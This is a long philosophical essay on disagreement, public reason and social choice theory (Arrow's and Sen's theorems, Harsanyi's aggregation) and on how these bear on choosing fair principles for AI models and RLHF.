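Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected that people disagree about justice as much as they do about religion. Socialists and libertarians share no principle for dividing wealth, and a country can't wait for them to agree on one before it passes a budget. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he defended majority voting as a way of respecting people who disagree. Each person's opinion counts equally towards the result, and nobody has to soften her view for the sake of harmony.

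The American philosopher Thomas Christiano added, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), that people must be able to *see* that their society treats them as equals. We disagree about whose interests a policy serves, and most of us are biased towards our own. It is easier for us to check that everyone has one vote than to check that an official, even a sincere one, is weighing everyone's interests equally.

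If the vegetarian insisted on going somewhere else after her three friends voted for a steakhouse, she would be giving her own judgment more weight than theirs. On Christiano's account, she would be failing to treat them as equals. She can accept this and still think that eating meat is wrong.

Rawls made a similar point about Catholics who lose a vote on abortion. They needn't have abortions themselves, they can keep arguing, and they can recognise the law as legitimate without thinking it right. This is less comforting than it was in the restaurant example. A Catholic who believes abortion kills a child thinks the person with the most to lose had no vote, so for her the procedure was unfair from the start. Being free not to have an abortion herself doesn't address her main worry. Equal votes can't settle a dispute about whose interests count at all.

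Estlund has asked why, if fairness is all that matters, we shouldn't just toss a coin, which also favours nobody. Waldron's account suggests one reason is that a coin ignores what people think, while each vote pushes the result towards the voter's opinion. If 90 villagers want a bridge and 10 don't, a coin gives the 10 an even chance of stopping it.

Equal votes can lead to very unequal results. In Rae's example of three voters whose opinions are unrelated, each voter is on the losing side a quarter of the time. The chance of a given voter losing ten votes in a row is about one in a million (¼ to the power 10), so bad luck alone does not explain why a group always loses. From 1921 to 1972, the Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the parliament of Northern Ireland, with mostly Protestant support, while Catholics made up about a third of the population. Christiano accepts that majority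 decisions have less authority over a permanent minority, and that a majority has no authority to take away people's votes or basic liberties.

The 1998 peace agreement gave Northern Ireland an assembly in which some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. This protects the smaller side, but it also lets either side block change, so Rae's complaint about vetoes applies. Which rule is fairer depends on how deeply the society is divided, and somebody has to judge that before anyone votes.

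### Who counts as reasonable?

Public reason requires a justification that all reasonable people could accept, so much depends on who counts as reasonable. Rawls considered people reasonable if they offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them when others do, and if they accept the burdens of judgment as an explanation of why others disagree.

These conditions may exclude people who would make good neighbours. A devout woman might want equal rights for everyone, atheists included, and still think the truth of her religion is plain to anybody who reads scripture honestly. She rejects Rawls's explanation of disagreement, so she fails his second condition. The philosopher Leif Wenar made a similar objection in 1995 and recommended a definition without the burdens of judgment. That seems a good change, since the woman's willingness to cooperate matters more than her theory of why people disagree.

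A theocrat who would force his faith on everyone also fails the first condition, and no repair of this kind will include him. Rawls's defenders reply that the theocrat keeps his vote, his right to speak and his right to a fair trial, and loses only the power to make a law illegitimate by objecting to it. This is a fair answer to the charge that Rawls would oppress the unreasonable, but the theocrat, like Nozick's imperialistic utopians, still has to live by a standard he rejects.

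People can also define "reasonable" in a way that favors their own opinions. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote in a footnote that any reasonable balance of the values at stake would give women a right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. That would have made many of his fellow citizens' views on abortion unreasonable. Four years later, he said the footnote expressed his opinion, not an argument. If Rawls could mistake his own opinion for the limits of what is reasonable, legislators and AI companies will probably do so more often.

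### Does public reason pass its own test?

A more abstract objection turns the standard on itself. *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason* credits it to Raz, Steven Wall, Allen Buchanan and David Enoch, among others. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A political rule is legitimate only if one can justify it to all reasonable citizens.
2. Some reasonable citizens reject 1.
3. So 1 fails its own test.

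One reply is that the first premise is a test for laws and not itself a law, just as a driving test applies to drivers and not to the law that requires it. This removes the formal contradiction, but critics can still object. Suppose most voters want state schools to teach their religion, and a court forbids it because atheists couldn't reasonably accept the grounds for it. If the voters think a law needs only true grounds, the court has decided against them by a standard they reject.

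Estlund replies differently. On his account, a view qualifies only if it accepts the requirement, so nobody whose objection counts rejects it. This is consistent, but it disqualifies Raz and Enoch's view because of their theory of legitimacy, which is harsh because neither wants to oppress anybody.

In a 2015 article, Enoch also attacked the idea that makes public reason attractive, that it is arrogant to impose a law on others because *I* believe in it. He argued that when someone votes to ban slavery, her reason is that slavery is wrong, not that she believes it is, and she claims no special weight for her own beliefs. He is right about her reason. But a voter who supports slavery can describe his own reason in the same way, and both have access to the truth only through what they believe. Public reason is an attempt to determine what the two may do to each other before they have settled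 who is right.

Public reason therefore imposes at least one value, the idea that citizens owe each other acceptable justifications. Its supporters can fairly say that an official religion would impose both that religion and a view about when coercion is justified. A survey could show whether fewer people would reject public reason than would reject any particular religion.

### Mouffe on what a consensus leaves out

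The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe denied that more careful definitions could solve the problem. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus is the temporary result of one side's dominance and always excludes someone. In her view, philosophers who call the excluded people unreasonable present a political victory as a finding of reason, which makes it harder to challenge. She also feared that people who see no real opposition within ordinary politics will look for it in extremist movements.

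Mouffe preferred a politics in which opponents treat one another as adversaries rather than as enemies to destroy. Adversaries fight hard but accept each other's right to fight. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. Socialists and conservatives would argue openly about which policies to adopt, and the losers would expect another chance to win.

Someone who rejects liberty and equality altogether would have no place in this contest either. Mouffe accepted that and said democrats should admit that they drew the boundary themselves. In practice, she and Rawls would exclude many of the same people. Her description has a clear advantage, because people find it easier to reopen a decision than a supposed requirement of reason. But she is less convincing when she suggests that every agreement is a victory for somebody, since it is hard to say who has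 dominated whom when two villages agree to drive on the same side of the road.

### Fair principles instead of true ones for AI

Philosophers have since applied these ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for fair principles for AI rather than the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, he says, evidence and argument wouldn't convince everyone, so a developer who built it into a powerful system would be imposing it on people who didn't accept it.

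He suggests three ways of finding fair principles. First, developers could start from an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the obvious candidate, because people in many traditions support them for different reasons. But the most widely accepted rights are rights not to suffer certain things, such as torture. They rule out some actions by a model but leave open most of what it should do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but they have much less support.

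One could also look for consensus in the ethical codes that companies and governments have written for AI. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 such documents and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But companies had written the largest share of the documents, few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia, and the same words meant different things in different documents. "Fairness" may mean only that a system shouldn't be biased, or it may also cover who gets rich from the system. Gabriel thinks it may be premature to speak of a consensus.

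His second suggestion is to ask what principles people would choose for AI from behind a veil of ignorance. He expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. On a strong version of this last principle, an AI system would have to help the world's poorest people to count as aligned, which most current products would presumably fail to do.

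The third is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion. Gabriel thinks this can make principles legitimate as well as justifiable, because people have actually endorsed them. He acknowledges that someone must still decide who votes and how, which is part of the broader question of whether the designer of a procedure can be neutral.

Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. This warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of his proposal, because a fair process can produce bad norms, as Kazeev and Phan pointed out, and anyone who corrects them needs a standard that didn't come from the process. Gabriel can reasonably ask for procedures that people can repeat, so that they can correct mistakes later, but this does little for those who suffer in the meantime.

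### Treating people's claims fairly

In a 2025 paper, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who works at Google, described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In a talk on the same subject at the University of Oxford, Gabriel criticised two common targets for AI: following people's intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". He thinks both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and too little weight to the need to justify the system's actions to those parties.

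Suppose a man asks an AI model to write him a job reference from an employer he never had. The model would follow his intentions by writing it. But the company that reads the reference has a claim not to be deceived, and the other applicants have a claim to a fair competition, even if none of them has ever used the model. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, argues that developers should align AI with principles produced by fair processes, and that these principles would be fuller and vary with the context. Such a process would almost certainly produce a principle against forged references. It is less clear what principle it would produce if the man had done the job and only wanted the model to leave out that he was often late.

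*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already raised the problem of who should write the rules for weighing each party's claims. It recommends fair public deliberation. It also observes that governments are in the best position to make laws about AI, but expresses hope that more participatory methods will develop.

Claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in automated decisions. Suppose a hospital's system has one rehabilitation place for two patients, whose claims have strengths of 3 and 2. Over a hundred such cases, a system that always picks the stronger claim would give nothing to people in the second patient's position. A lottery weighted 60 to 40 would give them about 40 of the hundred places,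 but about 40 people with stronger claims would miss out. So people who agree on the strength of each claim can still disagree about which procedure is fair.

### An experiment behind a veil of ignorance

Researchers can partly test what people would choose from behind a veil. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, report five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed a comprehension test and entered the analysis. All lived in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a small bonus, with an AI assistant that could help some of the group. (In four of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three members were people, but they were in fact computer programs.)

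The four members worked in fields with different numbers of trees. Each participant had to choose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the fields would yield 4, 8, 16 and 20 trees without help. An assistant that helps the two poorest members might raise their yields to 10 and 12, for a group total of 58. An assistant that works where trees are thickest might raise the two richest members' yields to 24 and 32, for a total of 68. Someone who doesn't know which field is hers can expect 17 trees on average if the assistant maximises the harvest and 14.5 if it helps the disadvantaged. But she could end up with only 4 trees if it maximises the harvest, compared with at least 10 if it helps the disadvantaged.

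The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn their field either before or after choosing. They compared the two groups using an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that they don't. If 40% of the people who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63% of those who chose behind the veil, before learning their field, did the same.

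| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, with the harvest only described | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same, with a larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live game, in which participants moved a figure around | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were computer programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
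| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", with charts | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the best estimates, and they suggest that the veil makes a moderate difference. The first study found a very large effect, but its estimate is the least precise.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now have gained by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest and were then given a poor field mostly gave up their principle, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29% kept it) or not (33%). This is some support for Rawls, who expected people to stand by principles that help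 the disadvantaged once they knew their place in society. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

The researchers think that the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for 2.5% or less. The figure for fairness probably overstates its influence, because participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged will naturally say that it seemed fair.

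The fifth study is harder to interpret. It was small, but the first and fourth studies were about as small and did find an effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words to reason about it morally. A phrase like "most disadvantaged" may also prompt people to give the answer that sounds kind, and they may do so more readily when they don't know what they stand to lose.

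The options offered also affect which principle people choose behind the veil. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that veil-of-ignorance reasoning made people *more* willing to favour the greater good, for instance by sacrificing some lives to save a greater number. In older laboratory studies by Norman Frohlich and others, people liked a mixed principle that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the rest, an option the harvesting studies didn't offer. So the veil doesn't seem to lead people to the same principle in every case.

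The experiment also hid much less than Rawls's veil does. Participants didn't know their field, but they knew their religion, politics and moral opinions. Not knowing your field may stop you from favouring your own financial interests, but it won't stop you from favouring your own values. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about conflicts of interest, but very little about whether people who disagree about blasphemy or abortion could agree on how a model should respond. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers called their study only part of the puzzle and said it was still an open question how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing AI's values.

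### What agreement on a procedure leaves unsolved

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that even if a fair process produces principles everyone accepts, someone still has to interpret them, because general principles don't settle what to do in particular cases. Suppose everyone agrees that a model should respect privacy and help prevent harm. A mother then pastes in her teenage son's private messages and asks whether he sounds suicidal. The two principles conflict, and people who voted for both may disagree about which comes first. They could vote on this case too, but a model faces too many cases for people to vote on each.

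LaCroix accepts that a fair process can reduce conflict over whose values count, but argues that developers may still give a system a measurable target that differs from what people wanted, and that the people affected may know too little about the system to notice. He also doubts that a completely fair process is possible in practice, because people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over it.

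His main example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Suppose a town votes, after a full and fair debate, to send its police where crime is highest. Two districts have equal amounts of crime, but for historical reasons one has three patrols and the other has one. If each patrol makes ten arrests a month, the records show 30 arrests in the first district and 10 in the second. Software that treats arrests as a measure of crime will recommend keeping three-quarters of the patrols in the first district, and the next month's arrests will seem to support that recommendation.

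The residents of that district accepted both the vote and the principle, but they now live under a different rule, that police should go where they have made arrests before. Nobody voted for that rule, and most people in either district would probably reject it. Gabriel could reply that he never claimed a fair choice of principles would solve the technical part of alignment, and that the town can hold another vote on how to measure crime. Before it can, someone outside the police department has to find out what the software is counting.

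## What the theorems on combining preferences prove

A vote looks like a good way to find out what a group wants without imposing anything on it. But the result can depend as much on how one counts the votes as on what people want. Suppose nine people share an AI assistant and must decide how it should respond when someone asks whether abortion is wrong. It could give a verdict (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). They rank these options as follows:

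| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so A wins and the assistant gives a verdict. If the group holds a runoff between the top two options, A and C, the two people who ranked B first turn to C, and C wins by five votes to four. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so B wins with 11 points, against 8 each for A and C.

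Each option wins under one of the three rules, even though everyone votes honestly and nobody's preferences change. B probably has the best claim, since it would beat A by five to four and C by six to three in head-to-head votes, and nobody ranks it last. But seven people would miss their first choice if B won, compared with five for A and six for C. If we judged decisions by how many people's first choices they override, B, the compromise, would be the worst of the three.

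Now suppose the three people who want the assistant to decline decide that setting out both sides makes a terrible view look respectable. They would prefer even a verdict, so they now rank the options C, A, B. Seven of the nine then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the group chooses, most of its members would prefer another option. If they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

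The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If three people each rank three options without ties, majorities form a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings. Real people's rankings aren't random, so cycles may be rarer or more common in practice.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wanted to know whether a better rule could avoid this sort of trouble. Earlier writers had mostly studied one voting rule at a time. In 1950 Arrow began instead with conditions that he thought any reasonable rule should meet, and asked which rules meet them all. There were five:

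1. The rule produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle, for a wide range of preferences that people might have.
2. If the group ranks x above y, and x then moves up in somebody's ranking while nothing else changes, the group still ranks x above y.
3. How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each member ranks x against y. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
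4. The rule is not *imposed*. An imposed rule has some pair of options, x and y, for which the group can never rank y above x, even if every member prefers y.
5. The rule is not *dictatorial*. Under a dictatorial rule, there is one person such that whenever he prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow proved that if people can rank at least three options in any way they like, every rule that meets the first three conditions must be "either imposed or dictatorial".

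Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it breaks the third condition. In the original example, A and C tie on 8 points. Once the three people move A above B, A has 11 points and C still has 8. The group then ranks A above C, although none of the nine people has changed how they rank A against C.

### How the proof works

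Arrow gave his proof for two people, here called Ann and Ben, and three options, again called A, B and C. He first showed that if Ann and Ben both prefer one option to another, the group must rank that option higher. He then showed that if they disagree about two options, the group must rank those options as tied.

To see why, suppose Ann ranks the options A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, C, A. Suppose also that Ann gets her way on A and B, so the group ranks A above B. The group ranks B above C because both prefer B to C, so it must rank A above C. But Ben prefers C to A, so Ann has won that comparison as well, and by the third condition she will win it whenever they disagree in this way. Arrow repeated this step for the remaining comparisons to show that Ann would win all of them, making her a dictator.

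To complete the proof, suppose Ann ranks the options A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, A, B.

1. Both prefer A to B, so the group ranks A above B.
2. They disagree about B and C, so the group ranks B and C as tied.
3. From 1 and 2, the group ranks A above C.
4. But they disagree about A and C, so the group ranks A and C as tied.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no rule for Ann and Ben can meet all five conditions.

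Adding more people doesn't help. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) outlines the usual proof for larger groups. A set of members is "decisive" if the whole group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set prefers x to y. In a group of nine, all nine together are decisive, because the group follows a unanimous preference. The proof shows that any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set.

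The nine people's cycle shows how. Suppose that any six of them are decisive. The four who rank the options A, B, C and the two who rank them B, C, A all prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If it also ranks A above C, the four have prevailed over the other five, who all prefer C to A. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, so B must rank above A, and the two have prevailed over the other seven. Either way, a smaller set has won a comparison against everyone else. A further step, much like Arrow's argument about Ann, shows that a set that wins one comparison this way wins them all. The smaller set is therefore decisive too, and repeating the argument shrinks it to one person.

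### What "imposed" means in the theorem

Arrow's phrase "either imposed or dictatorial" doesn't prove that every account of the common good imposes someone's values, because he used "imposed" much more narrowly than we ordinarily do. He meant that the rule fixes some comparison between options in advance, so that people couldn't change it even if they all wanted to. Suppose the nine people vote only on whether the assistant should give a verdict or decline, and the vote splits five to four. Majority rule is neither imposed nor dictatorial in Arrow's sense, but it still overrides the four who lose, and it may impose on them a standard they reject.

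A rule can also fail the test without overriding anyone. The floor that Kazeev and Phan propose for AI models is imposed in Arrow's sense, because a model that keeps to it won't invent a customer's testimonial even if all its users want it to. If none of them wants invented testimonials, the floor overrides no one. But such a floor doesn't avoid the theorem, because Arrow noted that the problem remains when a rule fixes some comparisons in advance, as long as people are free to rank some other three options as they please. A developer who has ruled out lying therefore still faces the problem when choosing between A, B and C.

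"Dictator" is a misleading word too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, has no opinions and copies whoever sits closest to him. Zelig therefore always agrees with at least one other member, so a majority vote never goes against him. In Arrow's sense he is a dictator, but he has no power over anyone. The example works only because Zelig's habit limits which combinations of opinions can arise. If people can have any preferences, a dictator will sometimes get his way against everybody else, which is closer to what we normally mean by the word.

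The American political scientist William Riker went further than Arrow and argued in 1982 that the theorem undermines the idea of government by the will of the people, which Schumpeter had attacked on other grounds. Riker was right that no rule meeting Arrow's conditions can extract a coherent ranking from every possible set of opinions, though some sets do produce one. Before the three people changed their minds, majorities of the nine preferred B to C, C to A and B to A, which ranks B first, C second and A last. The theorem is a reason to doubt anyone who claims that a voting result always reveals what the people want, but it doesn't show that they never want anything together.

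### Later versions of the theorem

Arrow's original statement of his theorem contained a small mistake, which Julian Blau found in 1957. Roughly, Arrow had required only that people be free to rank some three options in any order, and a person can dictate the ranking of those three without dictating everything else. Blau repaired the theorem but, according to Le Breton and Weymark, added an unnecessary condition.

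In 1963 Arrow published the version that most textbooks now use. It requires the rule to handle any set of rankings, and replaces the second and fourth conditions with unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. An imposed rule breaks this condition, so only dictatorship remains. This version is harder to dismiss, because almost everybody who believes in a common good will accept unanimity. If all nine people would rather the assistant set out both sides than decline, it seems perverse to say that declining is better for them as a group.

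Dropping the unanimity condition gains us very little, as the American economist Robert Wilson showed in 1972. Tanaka (2003) gives the result in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*. Suppose a rule handles all rankings, respects independence and fixes no comparison in advance. Then it has a dictator, or it has an "inverse dictator" whose preferences the group always reverses, or it ranks all options as tied whatever people want.

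### Which condition could we drop?

Arrow described his conditions as value judgements, so people may reasonably reject one of them. The economist James Buchanan attacked the demand for a collective ranking in 1954. A person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but Buchanan saw no reason to expect the same consistency from a group. Arrow later answered that without a consistent ranking, a group's choice may depend on the path it takes to reach that choice. In the nine people's cycle, for example, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

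We could require consistency only of the group's strict preferences and not of its ties, so that A could tie with B and B with C while A still ranked above C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, if we keep Arrow's other conditions, we then get an oligarchy instead of a dictator. The group follows the oligarchs when they all agree, and any one of them can stop it from ranking an option above one they strictly prefer. If everyone is an oligarch, the rule is much like Wicksell's unanimity rule, and every member has a veto. The nine people don't unanimously prefer any option to any other, so this rule would give them a three-way tie and no help in choosing.

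Independence looks like a better candidate. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after people have voted. Suppose two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. If first place earns 4 points, second place 3, and so on down to 1, x beats z by 10 points to 8. If y dies and the voters score the remaining three candidates from 3 to 1, x and z tie at 7. It does seem strange that y's death should take away x's win, when all three voters ranked x above y.

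The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this example isn't about independence as Arrow defined it. His condition concerns what happens when preferences change, but when y dies, only the available options change. One can also defend the Borda count's behaviour. Someone who ranks another option between A and C may well care more about the difference between them than someone who ranks them next to each other, and the Borda count uses this evidence. The evidence is weak, because the gap between a first and a second choice may be huge for one voter and tiny for another. Anyone who drops independence in order to use such evidence has started to measure how strongly people feel, and could probably find a better measure than places in a ranking.

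### Preferences that fit on a line

Arrow thought the most promising way around his theorem was to stop requiring a rule to work for every combination of opinions. If people's values are similar enough, majority voting may never produce a cycle. The Scottish economist Duncan Black had already found an important case of this in 1948. Suppose the options lie on a line, like temperatures from cold to hot. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if she has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone who wants the room at 20 degrees would prefer 22 to 24, and 18 to 16, but she might rank 18 and 22 in either order.

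Black showed that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The winner is the median favourite, the one in the middle when we list everybody's favourites in order. This is why ten days would have won a majority vote among Rousseau's villagers.

With three options in a line, a ranking is single-peaked if it doesn't put the middle one last. The nine people's original rankings are single-peaked in the order A, B, C, with setting out both sides (B) halfway between giving a verdict and declining, because nobody ranked B last. Their favourites in order are A, A, A, A, B, B, C, C, C, so the median is B. When the three change their ranking to C, A, B, they put B last, and their preferences then have two peaks, one at each end. Reordering the options doesn't help, because each option is now somebody's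 last choice and one of them has to go in the middle.

Black's rule treats all voters alike and meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one requiring it to handle every possible ranking. This helps people who look for the common good in what citizens already share, because citizens have to agree only on how the options line up, not on which option is best. A socialist and a conservative can want very different tax rates and still have single-peaked preferences. There is also some evidence that discussion moves people towards this kind of agreement.

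But the result depends heavily on the options lying along a single line. According to Le Breton and Weymark, when options differ in more than one way, some version of Arrow's impossibility usually holds in the economic problems they survey. An AI model's answers can vary in how opinionated, blunt, detailed and cautious they are. Two people may agree that a model should be cautious about medicine but disagree about whether a blunt answer with a warning is better than a gentle one without a warning.

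Black solved the problem of cycles but did not answer the two-person argument about Ann and Ben's heater. If the four think it is cowardly to refuse to give a verdict on abortion, an assistant that sets out both sides is answering by a standard they reject, even though no majority would choose a different answer.

### Comparing how much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they treat a faint preference and a desperate one the same way. Arrow allowed no other information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. He accepted that his result depended heavily on this restriction, and he restated the theorem with the opening words "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility".

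If we don't exclude them, we can use better rules. Harsanyi published the best-known argument for one in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles, and the group's, are consistent in the way economists usually require. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. He proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

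The utilities here come from people's choices between gambles. If one of the four gives A a utility of 10, B a utility of 6 and C a utility of 0, she is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C. Suppose the nine people have the rankings that produced the cycle, with the following utilities:

| | A (verdict) | B (both sides) | C (decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
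| Each of the four | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of the three | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Each of the two | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Total if we double the numbers for one of the two | 52 | 54 | 45 |

The cycle has disappeared, because totals always form a ranking. With the original numbers, the assistant gives a verdict. But suppose we double the utilities of one of the two, Vera, from 0, 10 and 5 to 0, 20 and 10. B then becomes the winner, even though Vera would accept the same gambles on either scale, so we can't tell from her choices which scale is right.

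Harsanyi's theorem doesn't set these scales, so somebody has to. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 10 would treat people as though they had the same amount at stake, even if Vera is a doctor who has to use the assistant with frightened patients every day and another member will never ask it about abortion. We could ask people how much they care, but then, like Dora with the streetlight, they would have a reason to lie. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help unless we can also compare people. In 1970 the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen extended Arrow's theorem to the case where we can measure those strengths but can't compare them between people.

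Harsanyi thought that we can compare people by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes and upbringing. Most of us do this often. A nurse with one bed left decides which of two patients is in more pain, and a parent decides which child most needs to choose the film. These comparisons are rough, but that is often enough. If the restaurant would give one friend a serious allergic reaction and only bore the others, no sensible choice of scale would favour going there. Rough comparisons are less useful when the amounts at stake are close, as in the table, where doubling one person's numbers changes the answer. A planner who reports such a total as the common good has added her own judgement, as with the health budget.

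### Sen's liberal paradox

Every repair so far has kept the unanimity condition. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that this condition can conflict with the freedom to decide one's own affairs, which many people value at least as much. He thought that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer your walls white.

His most famous example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about an aristocrat's affair with a gamekeeper. Two men, Prude and Lewd, could leave it unread, or one of them could read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more than the book. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads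 it.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal who also accepts unanimity would then reason as follows:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He would rather not, so it is better that nobody reads it than that Prude does.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He wants to, so it is better that Lewd reads it than that nobody does.
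3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. By unanimity, it is better that Prude reads it than that Lewd does.

Each of the three outcomes is now worse than one of the others, so none is best. Sen proved more generally that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each.

Some ways around Arrow's theorem don't work for Sen's, because Sen didn't assume independence and needed only a best option, not a full ranking. The Borda count, for example, gives 3 points to Prude reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Lewd reading it. It avoids a cycle only by making Prude read a book he would rather leave alone.

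Suppose each man decides for himself whether to read the book. Prude leaves it alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred the reverse. They could sign a contract in which Prude promises to read it and Lewd promises not to. If they sign freely, it is hard to see why a liberal would object. But Lewd would still be tempted to read the book in secret, and somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading it.

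We could also deny that Lewd's enjoyment of Prude's discomfort or Prude's wish to keep Lewd pure deserves any weight. The unanimous preference in step 3 depends on both. This seems the most natural reply, but it means we can no longer accept a unanimous preference without considering people's reasons for it. And as Arrow pointed out, sorting preferences this way is itself a value judgement.

Another reply is to assume that people don't have such meddlesome preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* considers this reply for republican accounts of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit, among others, has defended. On these accounts, people aren't free if others could interfere with them at will, even if nobody wants to. Someone who has a right to read a book only while the neighbours don't mind therefore isn't free to read it, so a republican can't easily escape Sen's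 problem by assuming that the neighbours are tolerant.

Saari and Petron (2019) suggest limiting the rights instead, so that a person has the final say only if his choice doesn't place a strong burden on others. They read Sen's cycles as a sign that choices are imposing such burdens. In the example, when Prude chooses to leave the book unread, Lewd moves from his first choice to his last, and the same happens to Prude when Lewd chooses to read it. I doubt that this limit gives the right answer about books. If a burden can consist entirely of disliking what someone else reads, then a sufficiently offended neighbour can take away almost any freedom.

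Sen's paradox is a bigger problem for people who define the common good by unanimity than for people who want to avoid imposing values. If Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, the result goes against both men's preferences, because each would rather Prude had read it instead. But neither man has decided anything for the other, and a liberal may think that leaving them alone is worth an outcome they both like less.

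### Does this make universal AI alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to RLHF. He imagines a group of raters who represent a model's users well, each with a complete and consistent ranking of the model's possible outputs. The developer combines their rankings by some voting rule and trains the model on the result. Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for this purpose. He also claims that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone's values, because trying to do so will always violate some individual's private preferences.

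This second claim depends on Sen's theorem, not Arrow's. Mishra gives each of at least two raters a protected pair of outputs that differ only in ways private to that rater. He also requires the voting rule to respect unanimity, whatever people's rankings are. Under these assumptions, no rule can always respect the raters' private preferences.

But Mishra makes a stronger claim, that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Sen proved only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict. If Lewd didn't care what Prude read, there would be no paradox. Some people have since repeated the stronger claim as though it were established. For example, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites Mishra for the claim that RLHF "must necessarily override personal preferences". It may well do so in practice, given how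 many people use the same model, but that depends on what those people prefer, which the theorem can't establish.

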